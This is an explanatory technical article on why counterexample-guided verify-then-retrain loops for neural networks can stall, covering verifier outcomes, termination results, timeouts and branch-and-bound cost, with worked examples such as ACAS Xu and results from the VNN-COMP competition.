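# Why verify-then-retrain loops for neural networks stall: incomplete verifiers, timeouts and spurious counterexamples

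## What is a verify-then-retrain loop, and what can its verifier answer?

A verify-then-retrain loop is a procedure for building a neural network that provably satisfies a stated rule. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training tunes them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network that fits the examples may still break the rule on other inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that the rule holds for every permitted input, instead of testing a sample of them. If it finds an input that breaks the rule (a counterexample), training changes the parameters to remove that violation, and the verifier runs again on the new network. The loop ends when the verifier proves the rule.

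Researchers took the scheme from program synthesis, where its name is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Papers on neural networks also call it counterexample-guided repair, or a repair loop for short. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x and computes

N(x) = −ReLU(2x + 8) + 5·ReLU(−3x − 7) + 2,

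where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the nonlinear step in most of the networks that verifiers handle. The rule is that every x ≤ 0 must give N(x) ≤ 0. The network breaks it at x = −3, where N(x) = 10. To repair this, the procedure keeps the input, moves the output to the nearest value that the rule permits, here 0, and adds the pair (−3, 0) to the training data, along with nearby samples that also satisfy the rule. Correcting one point may not be enough. This network breaks the rule at every x below −41/17, or about −2.41, so the retrained version may still fail somewhere else, and the verifier has to check it again. As Zavatteri and colleagues point out, the rounds may go on forever even when a network that obeys the rule exists.

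### The two alternating problems

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write the loop as two optimisation problems that take turns. Let θ stand for all the parameters and X for the set of permitted inputs. The satisfaction value g(θ,x) is a number that is at least 0 exactly when the network with parameters θ obeys the rule at x. In the small example g(θ,x) = −N(x), so g is −10 at x = −3. The property to prove is

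g(θ,x) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

and it holds exactly when the smallest value of g over X is at least 0. Round k of the loop first looks for that smallest value and then retrains:

- Verification: find xₖ that minimises g(θₖ₋₁, x) over all x in X. If the minimum is at least 0, stop.
- Removal: find θₖ that minimises J(θ) subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for the stored points x₁, …, xₖ.

J measures how well the network performs its ordinary task. It can be the training loss, or the distance between the new parameters and the original ones. Without J, a network that gives the same harmless output for every input might count as a repair.

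The full repair problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each x in X, and the removal step keeps only the finitely many that the verifier has found so far. If the loop stops, θ is also the best choice for the full problem, because it is the best choice under those few constraints and satisfies all the others. "Best" usually means locally best, since neither problem is easy to solve for a neural network. Practical loops loosen both steps. Many verifiers stop at the first violation they find instead of looking for the worst one, which affects whether the loop is guaranteed to end, and the removal step is often ordinary gradient training with a penalty on violations or with extra data.

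### An aircraft rule and a global rule

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines a proposed replacement, an array of 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

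One of their ten rules, φ₂, concerns an intruder that is far away and slow: at least 55,947.691 feet off and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. In that region "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score, which would make it the worst advice available. With y₁ for its score and y₂ to y₅ for the other four,

g(θ,x) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

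The maximum must exclude y₁. Boetius and colleagues include it in their printed formula, so g as written can never be negative.

Katz and colleagues checked φ₂ on 36 networks and found counterexamples on 35. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. A counterexample shows that the network and the rule disagree. Someone still has to decide which of them is wrong, but a repair loop assumes that the rule is right.

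Other rules compare the network's outputs at two inputs. The standard case is monotonicity, which requires that the output not fall when one chosen input feature rises and the others stay fixed. A network that estimates how many records a database query will match needs this property, since a wider query cannot match fewer records. If f is the network and x′ equals x except for a larger value in the chosen feature, then g(θ,(x,x′)) = f(x′) − f(x), and X is the set of all such pairs. The rule is global because it covers the whole domain, not just inputs near known examples.

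A verifier can check such a rule on two side-by-side copies of the network. Katz and colleagues used this construction for a global robustness rule but could prove it only on small networks, since the copies double the number of ReLUs and the input region is large. Tools now at least support the format. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the contest's new specification language can express rules that apply one network several times, and that one benchmark consists of 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks.

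### How a modern verifier works

Alpha-beta-CROWN won that competition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps the verifier usually follows. It first runs an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a large batch of points, follows the gradient of g downhill, and after each step moves any point that has left X back inside. The run ends if any point reaches a violation. Failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists, because the descent paths may have missed it.

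The verifier next runs a single pass of bound propagation, which computes a lower bound on g that holds on all of X. The only parts of the network it has to approximate are ReLUs whose input z can take either sign, ranging from some ℓ < 0 to some u > 0. It bounds each of these ReLUs from below by the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1, and from above by the line u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). For ℓ = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0. Gaps like this make the final bound loose. The verifier substitutes the lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input, to get a linear function aᵀx + b that lies below g everywhere in X. When X is a box, it minimizes this function by setting each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. If the minimum is above 0, the property holds.

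If the bound is not positive, the property may still be true, and the verifier moves on to branch and bound. It cuts X in two, bounds g on each half, discards any piece with a positive bound and cuts the remaining pieces again. The simplest policy is to cut the longest side, but it works better in practice to cut the coordinate with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), which affects the bound most. On smaller pieces, fewer ReLU inputs can take either sign and the lines fit more closely. The verifier also repeats the attack on these pieces. A GPU handles tens of thousands of pieces at once, but their number can grow too fast for it to keep up, so the search has a time limit. The solver's default is 360 seconds. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 standard ACAS Xu problems.

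The competition results give a rough idea of what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack and bound propagation and then stops. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs on the regular track, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Part of the difference is hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Still, an attack that takes little compute seems to find most of the violations that any tool finds, while most of the proofs take more work.

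### A violation that no input produces

A small example shows how a bound can suggest a violation that does not exist. For x between 0 and 1, let

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5.

This two-copy rule requires that, for a network consisting of one ReLU, raising the input by 1 raises the output by at least 0.5. Neither copy's ReLU receives a negative input here, so the margin is g(x) = (x + 1) − x − 0.5 = 0.5 for every x, and the property holds.

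Interval bounds, the crudest form of bound propagation, keep only a range for each intermediate quantity. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the lowest value these ranges allow is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. No input can produce this value, because x would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. A tool that reported it as a violation would be reporting a spurious counterexample, one that exists in the verifier's approximation but not in the network.

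Cutting the interval in half removes the problem:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the lower bound is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, it is 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.

Both bounds are at least 0, which proves g ≥ 0 on the whole interval. The interval bound on a piece of width w is 0.5 − w, so cutting the interval into quarters would give 0.25. The backward linear pass needs no cut here. It treats x as the same variable in both terms, so the two copies cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5. Li and colleagues say that linear bounds are much tighter than interval bounds because they preserve these dependencies.

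### What the verifier can return

A verification run produces an upper and a lower bound on the true minimum of g. The upper bound is the lowest value of g that the attack has found at an actual input, and the lower bound comes from bound propagation. The property holds if the lower bound is at least 0 and fails if the upper bound is negative. If the run ends with a negative lower bound and an upper bound of at least 0, the result is inconclusive.

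| Outcome | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | g ≥ 0 on all of X, provided the verifier is sound | Katz and colleagues: rule φ₄ on 42 ACAS Xu networks |
| Genuine counterexample | The network itself has g < 0 at a permitted input | Katz and colleagues: rule φ₈, on one network |
| Unknown | Nothing; the method ran to its end and its bounds were too loose | SuperSimple, when bound propagation falls short |
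| Timeout | Nothing; time ran out with pieces of X still open | Katz and colleagues: rule φ₇ |
| Unconfirmed violation | A reported point at which the network has not clearly shown g < 0 | Ladner and colleagues: borderline points in the competition |

The counterexample to φ₈ was an early, manual example of the loop. It was an input on which the network's output contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Tools differ in how much detail they give about a failure. The alpha-beta-CROWN interface reports only "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", so a timeout and a loose bound can both reach the training step as "unknown".

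Checking an unconfirmed violation takes little computation, because running the network once at the reported point gives the value of g there. The competition does this for every counterexample a tool submits. If the input is permitted but the output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the point in a separate class. The tool then keeps its score, but the point does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

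### Soundness, completeness and falsifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real violation. An incomplete verifier, such as SuperSimple, may answer "unknown" however long it runs. Boetius and colleagues use the two words differently, for programs that search for counterexamples. Such a program is sound if the values it reports are valid upper bounds on the minimum, and complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

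Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because each ReLU has only two modes: it passes its input on, or it outputs 0. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and if the rule is linear too, a standard linear-programming method can decide whether a violation exists. Katz and colleagues use this to prove their method complete. An ACAS Xu network has at most 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, which is finite but far too many to check one by one. Their program avoided nearly all of them and still ran out of time on φ₇. A complete verifier may therefore miss a given deadline, and the loop then gets no answer, as can also happen with an incomplete verifier.

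A falsifier, such as PGD, only searches for violations. It can end a verification run early by finding a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. SobolBox, a falsifier in the 2026 competition, nevertheless returns "holds" when its sampled and optimised outputs stay clear of a violation, and its author describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A repair loop that stopped on such an answer would produce a well-tested network without proving that it satisfies the property.

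A verifier that is sound in theory can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts range from 1 for alpha-beta-CROWN to 955 for Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

### Margin, tolerance and looseness

The training margin m is one of three quantities that determine how well the training step and the verifier work together. It is the minimum satisfaction value required at the stored points during training, g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ m, and is set above 0, the minimum the property requires. Boetius and colleagues set m to 10⁻⁴ in their network repairs and to 10⁻² in a separate method for linear regression models.

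The verifier tolerance t is the largest violation that the verifier may ignore, so "proved" means g ≥ −t. In a stability example from Li and colleagues, the theory requires an expression to be below 0, but the verifier only checks that it is below 10⁻⁶, so t is 10⁻⁶.

The verifier looseness e is the most by which the verifier's lower bound can fall below the true minimum of g. With interval bounds on the one-ReLU example, e is 1 on the whole interval, 0.5 when it is split into halves and 0.25 when it is split into quarters. The true minimum is 0.5 throughout, so the property is true, but the verifier cannot prove it until e falls to 0.5.

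## Can the loop run forever when every counterexample is real?

The loop can run forever even when every counterexample is real. Suppose the verifier is exact and has no time limit, so it always either proves the property or returns a real counterexample, and suppose training always reaches g ≥ 0 at the stored points. Whether the loop ends then depends on which counterexample the verifier picks and on the kind of model being repaired.

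Boetius and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier. An optimal verifier returns the input with the lowest value of g, the worst violation. An early-exit verifier, the more common kind, stops at the first input it finds where g is negative, however slightly. The table gives their results. "Not guaranteed" means that some runs never end, though others may end.

| Model | Input set X | Verifier | Does the loop end? |
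|---|---|---|---|
| g linear in x (linear regression, networks without nonlinear steps) | Polytope, a bounded region with flat faces | Optimal | Yes |
| g continuous and monotone in each input (a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron) | Box | Optimal | Yes, if the verifier prefers corners when several inputs tie |
| Neural network | Bounded | Optimal | Open |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Optimal | Not guaranteed |
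| Any model, even linear regression | Even a bounded interval | Early-exit | Not guaranteed |

### Real violations that achieve less and less

The proof for early-exit verifiers uses a model with one parameter, θ, and one input, x, that outputs θ − x. The input set X is the interval from 0 to 1, and the rule is that the output must not be negative. So g(θ,x) = θ − x, and the rule holds on all of X exactly when θ is at least 1. The loss J is |θ|, so the best repair is θ = 1.

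In each round the removal step looks for the θ closest to 0 that satisfies θ ≥ x at every stored point, and the answer is simply the largest stored x. With nothing stored, θ starts at 0. Every x above 0 is now a counterexample, and an early-exit verifier may return any of them. Suppose that in round N it returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2):

| Round | θ before the round | x returned | Violation found | Worst violation available |
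|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | 0.0001 | 0.51 |

The violation found in round N is 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). Over infinitely many rounds these amounts add up to 1/2, so θ approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1. In every round, all inputs between 1/2 and 1 break the rule.

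Every counterexample in this run is genuine, and training removes each one completely. The loop still stalls because the violations the verifier returns shrink towards zero as a fraction of the worst one, and because training raises θ only enough to fix the violation it was given, since J penalises any larger θ. An optimal verifier ends the same loop after one training step. At θ = 0 it returns x = 1, training sets θ = 1, and the lowest value of 1 − x on the interval is then 0.

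θ doesn't get stuck at 1/2 if the verifier always finds a violation at least a fixed fraction c of the size of the worst one. The gap 1 − θ is then multiplied by at most 1 − c in every round. If each violation found is exactly half the size of the worst one, θ takes the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching the correct value of 1 but never reaching it.

*Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (Oustry and Cerulli, 2023) proves a general version for problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. It assumes that θ comes from a bounded convex set, that g is linear in θ, that J is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola) and that some θ satisfies every constraint with room to spare. If the verifier always finds a violation at least 1 − δ times as large as the worst one, then after k rounds at least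 one candidate so far has a worst violation of at most a constant divided by (1 − δ)²(k + 2). The bound for a verifier that finds only a tenth of the worst violation is therefore 100 times larger than the bound for an exact one. The bound approaches zero without reaching it, and the method satisfies all the constraints only in the limit.

### When even the worst violation is not enough

The guarantee for linear models holds because a linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a corner, and there are finitely many corners. An optimal verifier must therefore eventually return a corner that it has returned before. Training already enforces g ≥ 0 at that corner, and no input gives a lower value, so the property holds everywhere. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so there can be at most 2ⁿ counterexamples. The argument extends to a single neuron because the verifier can start from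 any lowest point and move each input in the direction in which g does not rise, until it reaches a corner with the same value.

This argument fails for a network with hidden layers. Its lowest point can lie anywhere inside X and can move whenever training changes the parameters, so the loop may never produce the same point twice.

If X is also unbounded, the counterexamples can run off to infinity. Boetius and colleagues build their proof on

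g(θ,x) = ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1,

with every real number permitted as x and J = ReLU(−θ), which is 0 for any θ ≥ 0. The value θ = −1 satisfies the rule everywhere. From θ = 0, however, the worst violation is 1, and every x ≥ 0 attains it. If the verifier returns x = 0, the cheapest correction is θ = 1. The verifier can then return x = 1, training moves to θ = 2, and so on, ever further from the solution. Here the violations don't shrink at all. Ordinary gradient training would fail even earlier, because g is flat around these points and gives no direction for improvement.

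Practical rules rarely have this problem. The ACAS Xu rule φ₂ sets no upper limit on the distance to the intruder, but the networks accept only a limited range of inputs, so X is bounded.

Bounded inputs and an optimal verifier still don't guarantee an end for every kind of model. Take g(θ,x) = 2 + x² − 2θx for x between 0 and 2, with an original parameter of 2 and J = |θ − 2|. For θ between 0 and 2 the lowest point is x = θ, where g = 2 − θ², so the best repair is θ = √2. The loop runs as follows:

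- At θ = 2 the worst input is x = 2, with g = −2. The new constraint is 6 − 4θ ≥ 0, which gives θ = 3/2.
- At θ = 3/2 the worst input is x = 3/2, with g = −1/4, and training moves to θ = 17/12.
- At θ = 17/12 the value is g = −1/144, and training moves to θ = 577/408.

These steps are Newton's method for computing √2. Every θ is a fraction, so it never equals the irrational number √2, and with exact arithmetic the loop never ends. In practice this hardly matters, because the worst remaining violation after three counterexamples is about 0.000006. In the early-exit example, however, the worst violation always stays above 0.5. A loop that provably never ends can therefore be approaching a correct model or be stuck far from one.

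The √2 example doesn't settle the open row of the table, because its g is a curved function of x, while a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Nobody seems to have shown whether piecewise linearity forces the loop to end.

### Later termination proofs

Since 2023, researchers have found more conditions under which such loops end, but they have not settled whether the loop always ends for an ordinary network on a bounded input set. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general.

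The most informative newer result changes the training step and lets the verifier return any real violation. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) searches for Lyapunov functions, energy-like functions whose steady decrease proves that a system settles down. The candidate functions are linear in their parameters θ, so each counterexample rules out all parameters on one side of a flat boundary, and the correct parameters form a convex set. The learner chooses the analytic centre of the remaining region rather than minimising a loss. This centre is the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of its distances to the boundaries.

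This removes the stall in the θ − x example. Suppose θ may lie between 0 and 1.5, so the first centre is 0.75. If the verifier returns the weak counterexample x = 0.8, the next centre is 1.2 and the loop ends. Any other real counterexample would also have worked, since the new centre always lies more than halfway from x to 1.5. The final θ is 1.2, although 1 would be enough, because this learner does not use J.

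For d parameters in a cube with sides of length 1, the search can stop after k rounds once

γ²/d ≥ (1/2 + 2d·ln(1 + (k + 1)/(8d²))) / (2d + k + 1).

By then the learner has either found a correct θ, or the set of correct parameters is too thin to contain a ball of radius γ. With d = 3 and γ = 0.1, the formula gives about 8,800 rounds. The successful runs by Hsieh and colleagues proposed at most seven candidates, so the bound is very pessimistic. It also assumes that the correct parameters form a convex set, which is not true in general for networks with hidden layers.

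Two papers from November 2026 prove termination by making the number of possible events finite. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* synthesises certificates that neighbouring trajectories of a system converge. Its proof assumes a finite grid and an idealised learner that always satisfies the accumulated constraints. According to the paper, the resulting bound can be enormous, and the experiments, which use ordinary gradient training, do not test the assumption about the learner. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* proves termination by assuming that its joint repair step finds a repair whenever one exists, which gradient training of a network does not guarantee.

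Some tools stop after a fixed number of rounds. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) describes a loop for global rules such as monotonicity. If violations remain after the last round, the loop returns the network and an upper limit on how large they can be.

### Early exit in practice

Boetius and colleagues also tested how much the choice of verifier matters. They modified one verifier, ERAN, to run in either mode and used the same removal procedure, SpecRepair, which adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. The networks came from four sources:

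- a small image classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST), which had to keep its classification of 25 chosen images when no pixel changed by more than 0.03;
- the ACAS Xu networks that break φ₂;
- a network that predicts whether two particles will collide, with a similar robustness rule for groups of ten inputs;
- networks that predict roughly where a key sits in a sorted database.

Each repair had a time limit of three hours for MNIST and ACAS Xu and one hour for the others. Boetius and colleagues count two runtimes as equal if they differ by no more than 30 seconds. The entries below give the percentages of repair cases in which the optimal verifier was better, the early-exit verifier was better, and the two were equal, in that order. Failed repairs make up the remainder.

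| Networks | Cases | Less time | Fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 6 / 86 / 8 | 56 / 20 / 24 |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 79 / 18 / 3 |
| Particle collision | 100 | 9 / 10 / 74 | 56 / 28 / 9 |
| Database index | 50 | 0 / 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 / 92 |

Training on the worst violation usually saves rounds, as the theory suggests, but on the two larger kinds of network, finding it takes longer than the saved rounds would have. The early-exit loop repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks, while the optimal one ran out of time on six. On MNIST, the early-exit loop succeeded in 100% of cases and the optimal one in 96%. Repairs failed because they ran out of time or because training could not remove the counterexamples. No run took an exceptionally high number of rounds.

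Searching with a falsifier first can save more time. On MNIST, the loop began with projected gradient descent and called the early-exit verifier only when gradient descent found nothing more. This was the fastest method in 70% of cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone. Gradient descent was about ten times faster than the verifier and could still find larger violations. On ACAS Xu, however, gradient descent generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was fast there but sometimes added rounds or made the final verifier calls slower.

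These results don't contradict the theorem, which requires only one sequence of counterexamples that keeps the loop running forever. That sequence is peculiar because the verifier never returns a counterexample from the upper half of the interval. If the verifier selected at random among all the violations between θ and 1, the gap 1 − θ would halve on average in each round and would average about 0.001 after ten. Real verifiers don't select at random, but nothing evident would make them return ever smaller violations. The experiments also used a small training margin, which is absent from the theorem and can by itself keep the steps from shrinking to zero. Boetius and colleagues leave explaining why early exit works so well to future research. Their results make it a sensible default for networks of this size, although runs of a few hours cannot rule out a rare stall.

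### Repairs that the loops missed

A loop can also fail to repair a model that could be repaired. Boetius and colleagues checked for this on 100 linear regression models from the database index, which each predict the position of a key in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. Each rule limits the error to 100 positions over a short interval of keys. Since the model is linear, its largest error on the interval is at one of the two ends. Each rule therefore needs only two constraints instead of infinitely many, and a quadratic-programming solver can directly find the best repair or show that none exists.

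| Method | Within 100 positions | Within 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (repair loop) | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair (repair loop) | 58% | 94% |
| Direct solver | 72% | 97% |

These figures include models that already satisfied their rules. At the tighter limit, SpecRepair missed at least 14 models for which a repair existed, and Ouroboros missed at least 42. Verification is unlikely to be the cause, because checking a rule takes only two evaluations of the model. The loop also provably ends for linear models if it finds the worst violations and removes them exactly. But the experiment allowed SpecRepair only two rounds and Ouroboros five, and neither has an exact removal step. Ouroboros adds the counterexamples to the training data and fits the model again, which doesn't force the new model to obey the rule even at those points. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the round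 limits and inexact training.

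## What happens when the verifier times out or answers "unknown"?

When the verifier times out or answers "unknown", the loop gets no new constraint to train on. A counterexample would supply one that the current parameters break, so training would have to change them. The current parameters already satisfy every stored constraint, so without a new one an exact removal step would return the same network, and the verifier would run on the same problem with the same time limit. Gradient training may change the parameters slightly, but nothing directs it towards a network that the verifier can prove.

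A timeout or "unknown" also doesn't show whether the network is wrong or just hard to prove correct. Results from the 2026 competition give some idea of which is more common. One benchmark contains twelve networks from cersyve, a tool that trains safety certificates for control systems. SuperSimple, the entry that runs only an attack and bound propagation, found violations in six of them and reached no answer on the rest. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN proved the other six correct. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, SuperSimple reached no answer on 167 of 200 problems, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127 of them.

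So if an attack has failed, the property is probably true, at least on benchmarks like these. SoundnessBench shows the risk of relying on that, because it contains deliberately planted counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of them, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 in 60 problems.

### Why repaired networks are hard to verify

Repair tends to produce networks that satisfy the rule only narrowly. Suppose J measures the distance from the original parameters, which break the rule, and suppose X is closed and bounded and g is continuous. If the best repair had positive slack, so that g stayed above some s > 0 on all of X, the parameters could move slightly back towards the original without breaking the rule anywhere. That would lower J, so the repair would not be the best one. The best repair therefore has no slack, and g is exactly 0 at some input.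 In the θ − x example, the best repair is θ = 1, and g is 0 at x = 1.

If J is the training loss, the same argument applies unless the repaired network is at a local minimum of the loss. A training margin helps, but the one of 10⁻⁴ that Boetius and colleagues use guarantees only that much slack at the stored points and guarantees nothing between them. The verifier therefore tends to receive networks that have the least slack where the original network was wrong.

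### How many boxes a small slack needs

Small slack is expensive because the verifier's bounds have to be tighter than the slack. Suppose the verifier cuts X into boxes of width w, and its lower bound on each box falls below the true minimum there by at most c·w, for some constant c. If g is at least s on a box, the bound is sure to reach 0 once c·w ≤ s, which means w ≤ s/c. If X has n inputs that each range over a length D, the verifier needs D/w = cD/s boxes along each input, and in total about

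(cD/s)ⁿ boxes.

The one-ReLU example with interval bounds had c = 1, D = 1, s = 0.5 and n = 1. The formula gives two boxes, and cutting the interval in half was indeed enough. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and with c = 10 and D = 1, the numbers are much larger:

| Slack s | Box width needed | Boxes | Boxes per second to finish in 116 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.2 million | 28,000 |
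| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 billion | 86 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10²⁵ | about 10²³ |

A GPU that processes tens of thousands of boxes at once might handle the first row, but not the second. Halving the slack multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ for n inputs, or 32 for five inputs.

The assumption that looseness shrinks in proportion to width is realistic for simple bounds. *ReachLipBnB* (2022), a method for checking systems with neural network controllers, uses a Lipschitz constant L, the most a function can change per unit of distance. On any box whose diameter is at most 2s/L, the method's upper and lower bounds differ by at most s, so c is L/2 if w is the diameter.

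### When the count is too pessimistic

The formula describes a uniform worst case, in which g is close to s throughout X. Branch and bound cuts only the boxes it has not yet proved. Suppose g equals s at a single worst point and rises by at least a per unit of distance from it, measured along the coordinate that differs most. A box of width w can stay open only if g is below c·w somewhere in it, so it must lie within about c·w/a of the worst point. About (2c/a)ⁿ boxes fit into that neighbourhood whatever w is, so each halving of w leaves about the same number open, and the search needs about log₂(cD/s) halvings. In the five-input example, reducing the slack from 0.5 to 0.1 now adds two rounds of cutting, from five to seven, instead of multiplying the work by 3,125. The uniform count becomes relevant again when g stays close to its minimum over a large part of X.

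Bounds can also tighten faster than w shrinks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of linear pieces needed to approximate a smooth function to a given accuracy. The error on each piece grows with the square of its width. If a verifier's looseness behaved the same way, with 10·w² in place of 10·w, the earlier counts for slack 0.5 and 0.1 would fall to about 1,800 and 100,000. This rate does not hold across the kinks in a ReLU network.

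Many verifiers therefore split on the ReLUs, fixing one at a time in each of its two states. If k ReLUs can take either state on X, there are at most 2ᵏ combinations to check, however small the slack is. This limit still grows exponentially, but with the number of undecided ReLUs instead of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 input values, so halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, while CORA does both at once.

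*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 must keep its output at or above −2.5. The first lower bound on g is −2.1, but the verifier's counterexample is spurious, because the network obeys the rule at that point. The verifier splits on a ReLU, and both halves again produce spurious counterexamples. Of the next four subproblems, two have a bound of 0.4, which proves them. A third has a bound of −0.3 and another spurious counterexample, and the fourth has a bound of −1.4 and a genuine counterexample. If time had run out before the verifier reached these four subproblems, it would have answered "unknown", even though the network breaks the rule.

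### What makes verifiers time out

Ordinary benchmarks give little help in explaining timeouts, because nobody knows the right answer to the problems that no tool solves. Troxell and colleagues get around this by building networks whose classification provably stays the same when the input changes within a given range. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest competing score, plays the part of g. They ran five verifiers on 225 such problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each on a 32-core CPU server, and described each problem by a Difficulty Profile of five numbers:

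| Component | How Troxell and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Minimum margin | The smallest margin at a sample of permitted inputs |
| Interval gap | The minimum margin minus the interval lower bound, divided by the size of the minimum margin |
| Unstable fraction | The share of ReLUs whose input can take either sign, according to interval bounds |
| Local-region complexity | The logarithm of the number of distinct gradients at the sampled inputs, after scaling and rounding |
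| Effective gradient dimension | The average of (sum of absolute gradient entries)² / (sum of squared entries) |

The effective gradient dimension is roughly the number of inputs the margin depends on. A gradient of (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 9/3 = 3, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1.

The interval gap estimates e/s, where e is the looseness of interval bounds on the whole of X and s is the slack. If e is about cD, the gap is about cD/s, the number of boxes needed along each input. In sixteen problems from an older set of handwritten-digit networks, Troxell and colleagues measured gaps of at least 200,000. For these problems, a proof that cuts the inputs evenly and applies interval bounds would need about 200,000 cuts along every input that matters. Sampling can miss the smallest margin, so the true ratio may be higher.

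A large interval gap can slow verifiers down even when the network is otherwise simple. In one construction the margin is a concave function of the inputs, so its minimum over a box is always at a corner. The local-region complexity is 0 and the effective gradient dimension is close to 0, yet the verifiers slow down or time out as the interval gap grows. Other problems seem hard because sensitivity spreads over many inputs. Seven image problems from the oval21 set have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove any one of them. The unstable fraction has little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension is small. These are correlations, and Troxell and colleagues do not present the profile as a complete explanation of running times.

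Timeouts also depend on the tool. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to 2γ, for some γ > 0. At least one of the two must then be γ or more, which guarantees the margin. A verifier that bounds the two separately may treat both being 0 as possible and fail to prove the margin. PyRAT proved all 14 problems of this kind, alpha-beta-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2. But on a different set of 31 problems, with perturbations close to the largest the network tolerates, NeuralSAT proved 27 and the other three proved 19 each.

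Troxell and colleagues also varied how close a problem comes to failure. They placed the permitted box a chosen distance from a known point on the decision boundary, where the classification changes, and gave alpha-beta-CROWN 300 seconds for each problem:

| Distance to the boundary point | Proved | Timed out | Average time when proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 0 | 7.9 s |
| 0.001 | 4 | 1 | 6.6 s |
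| 0.0001 | 1 | 4 | 7.9 s |

The results change in the direction the box count predicts, although each row has only five problems and the distance is measured in the input space, not in g. Each problem either took about as long as the easy ones or did not finish, so a slightly longer limit would probably have changed little. For these networks, which use polynomials instead of ReLUs, the researchers checked by repeated numerical searches, not by proof, that no other part of the decision boundary enters the box, so a few of the timeouts could in principle hide real violations.

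### How often the best verifier gives no answer

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and left 6.2% unsolved. That figure combines timeouts, "unknown" answers and errors. The average conceals large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Time limit | Problems | Unsolved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 116 s | 186 | 0% |
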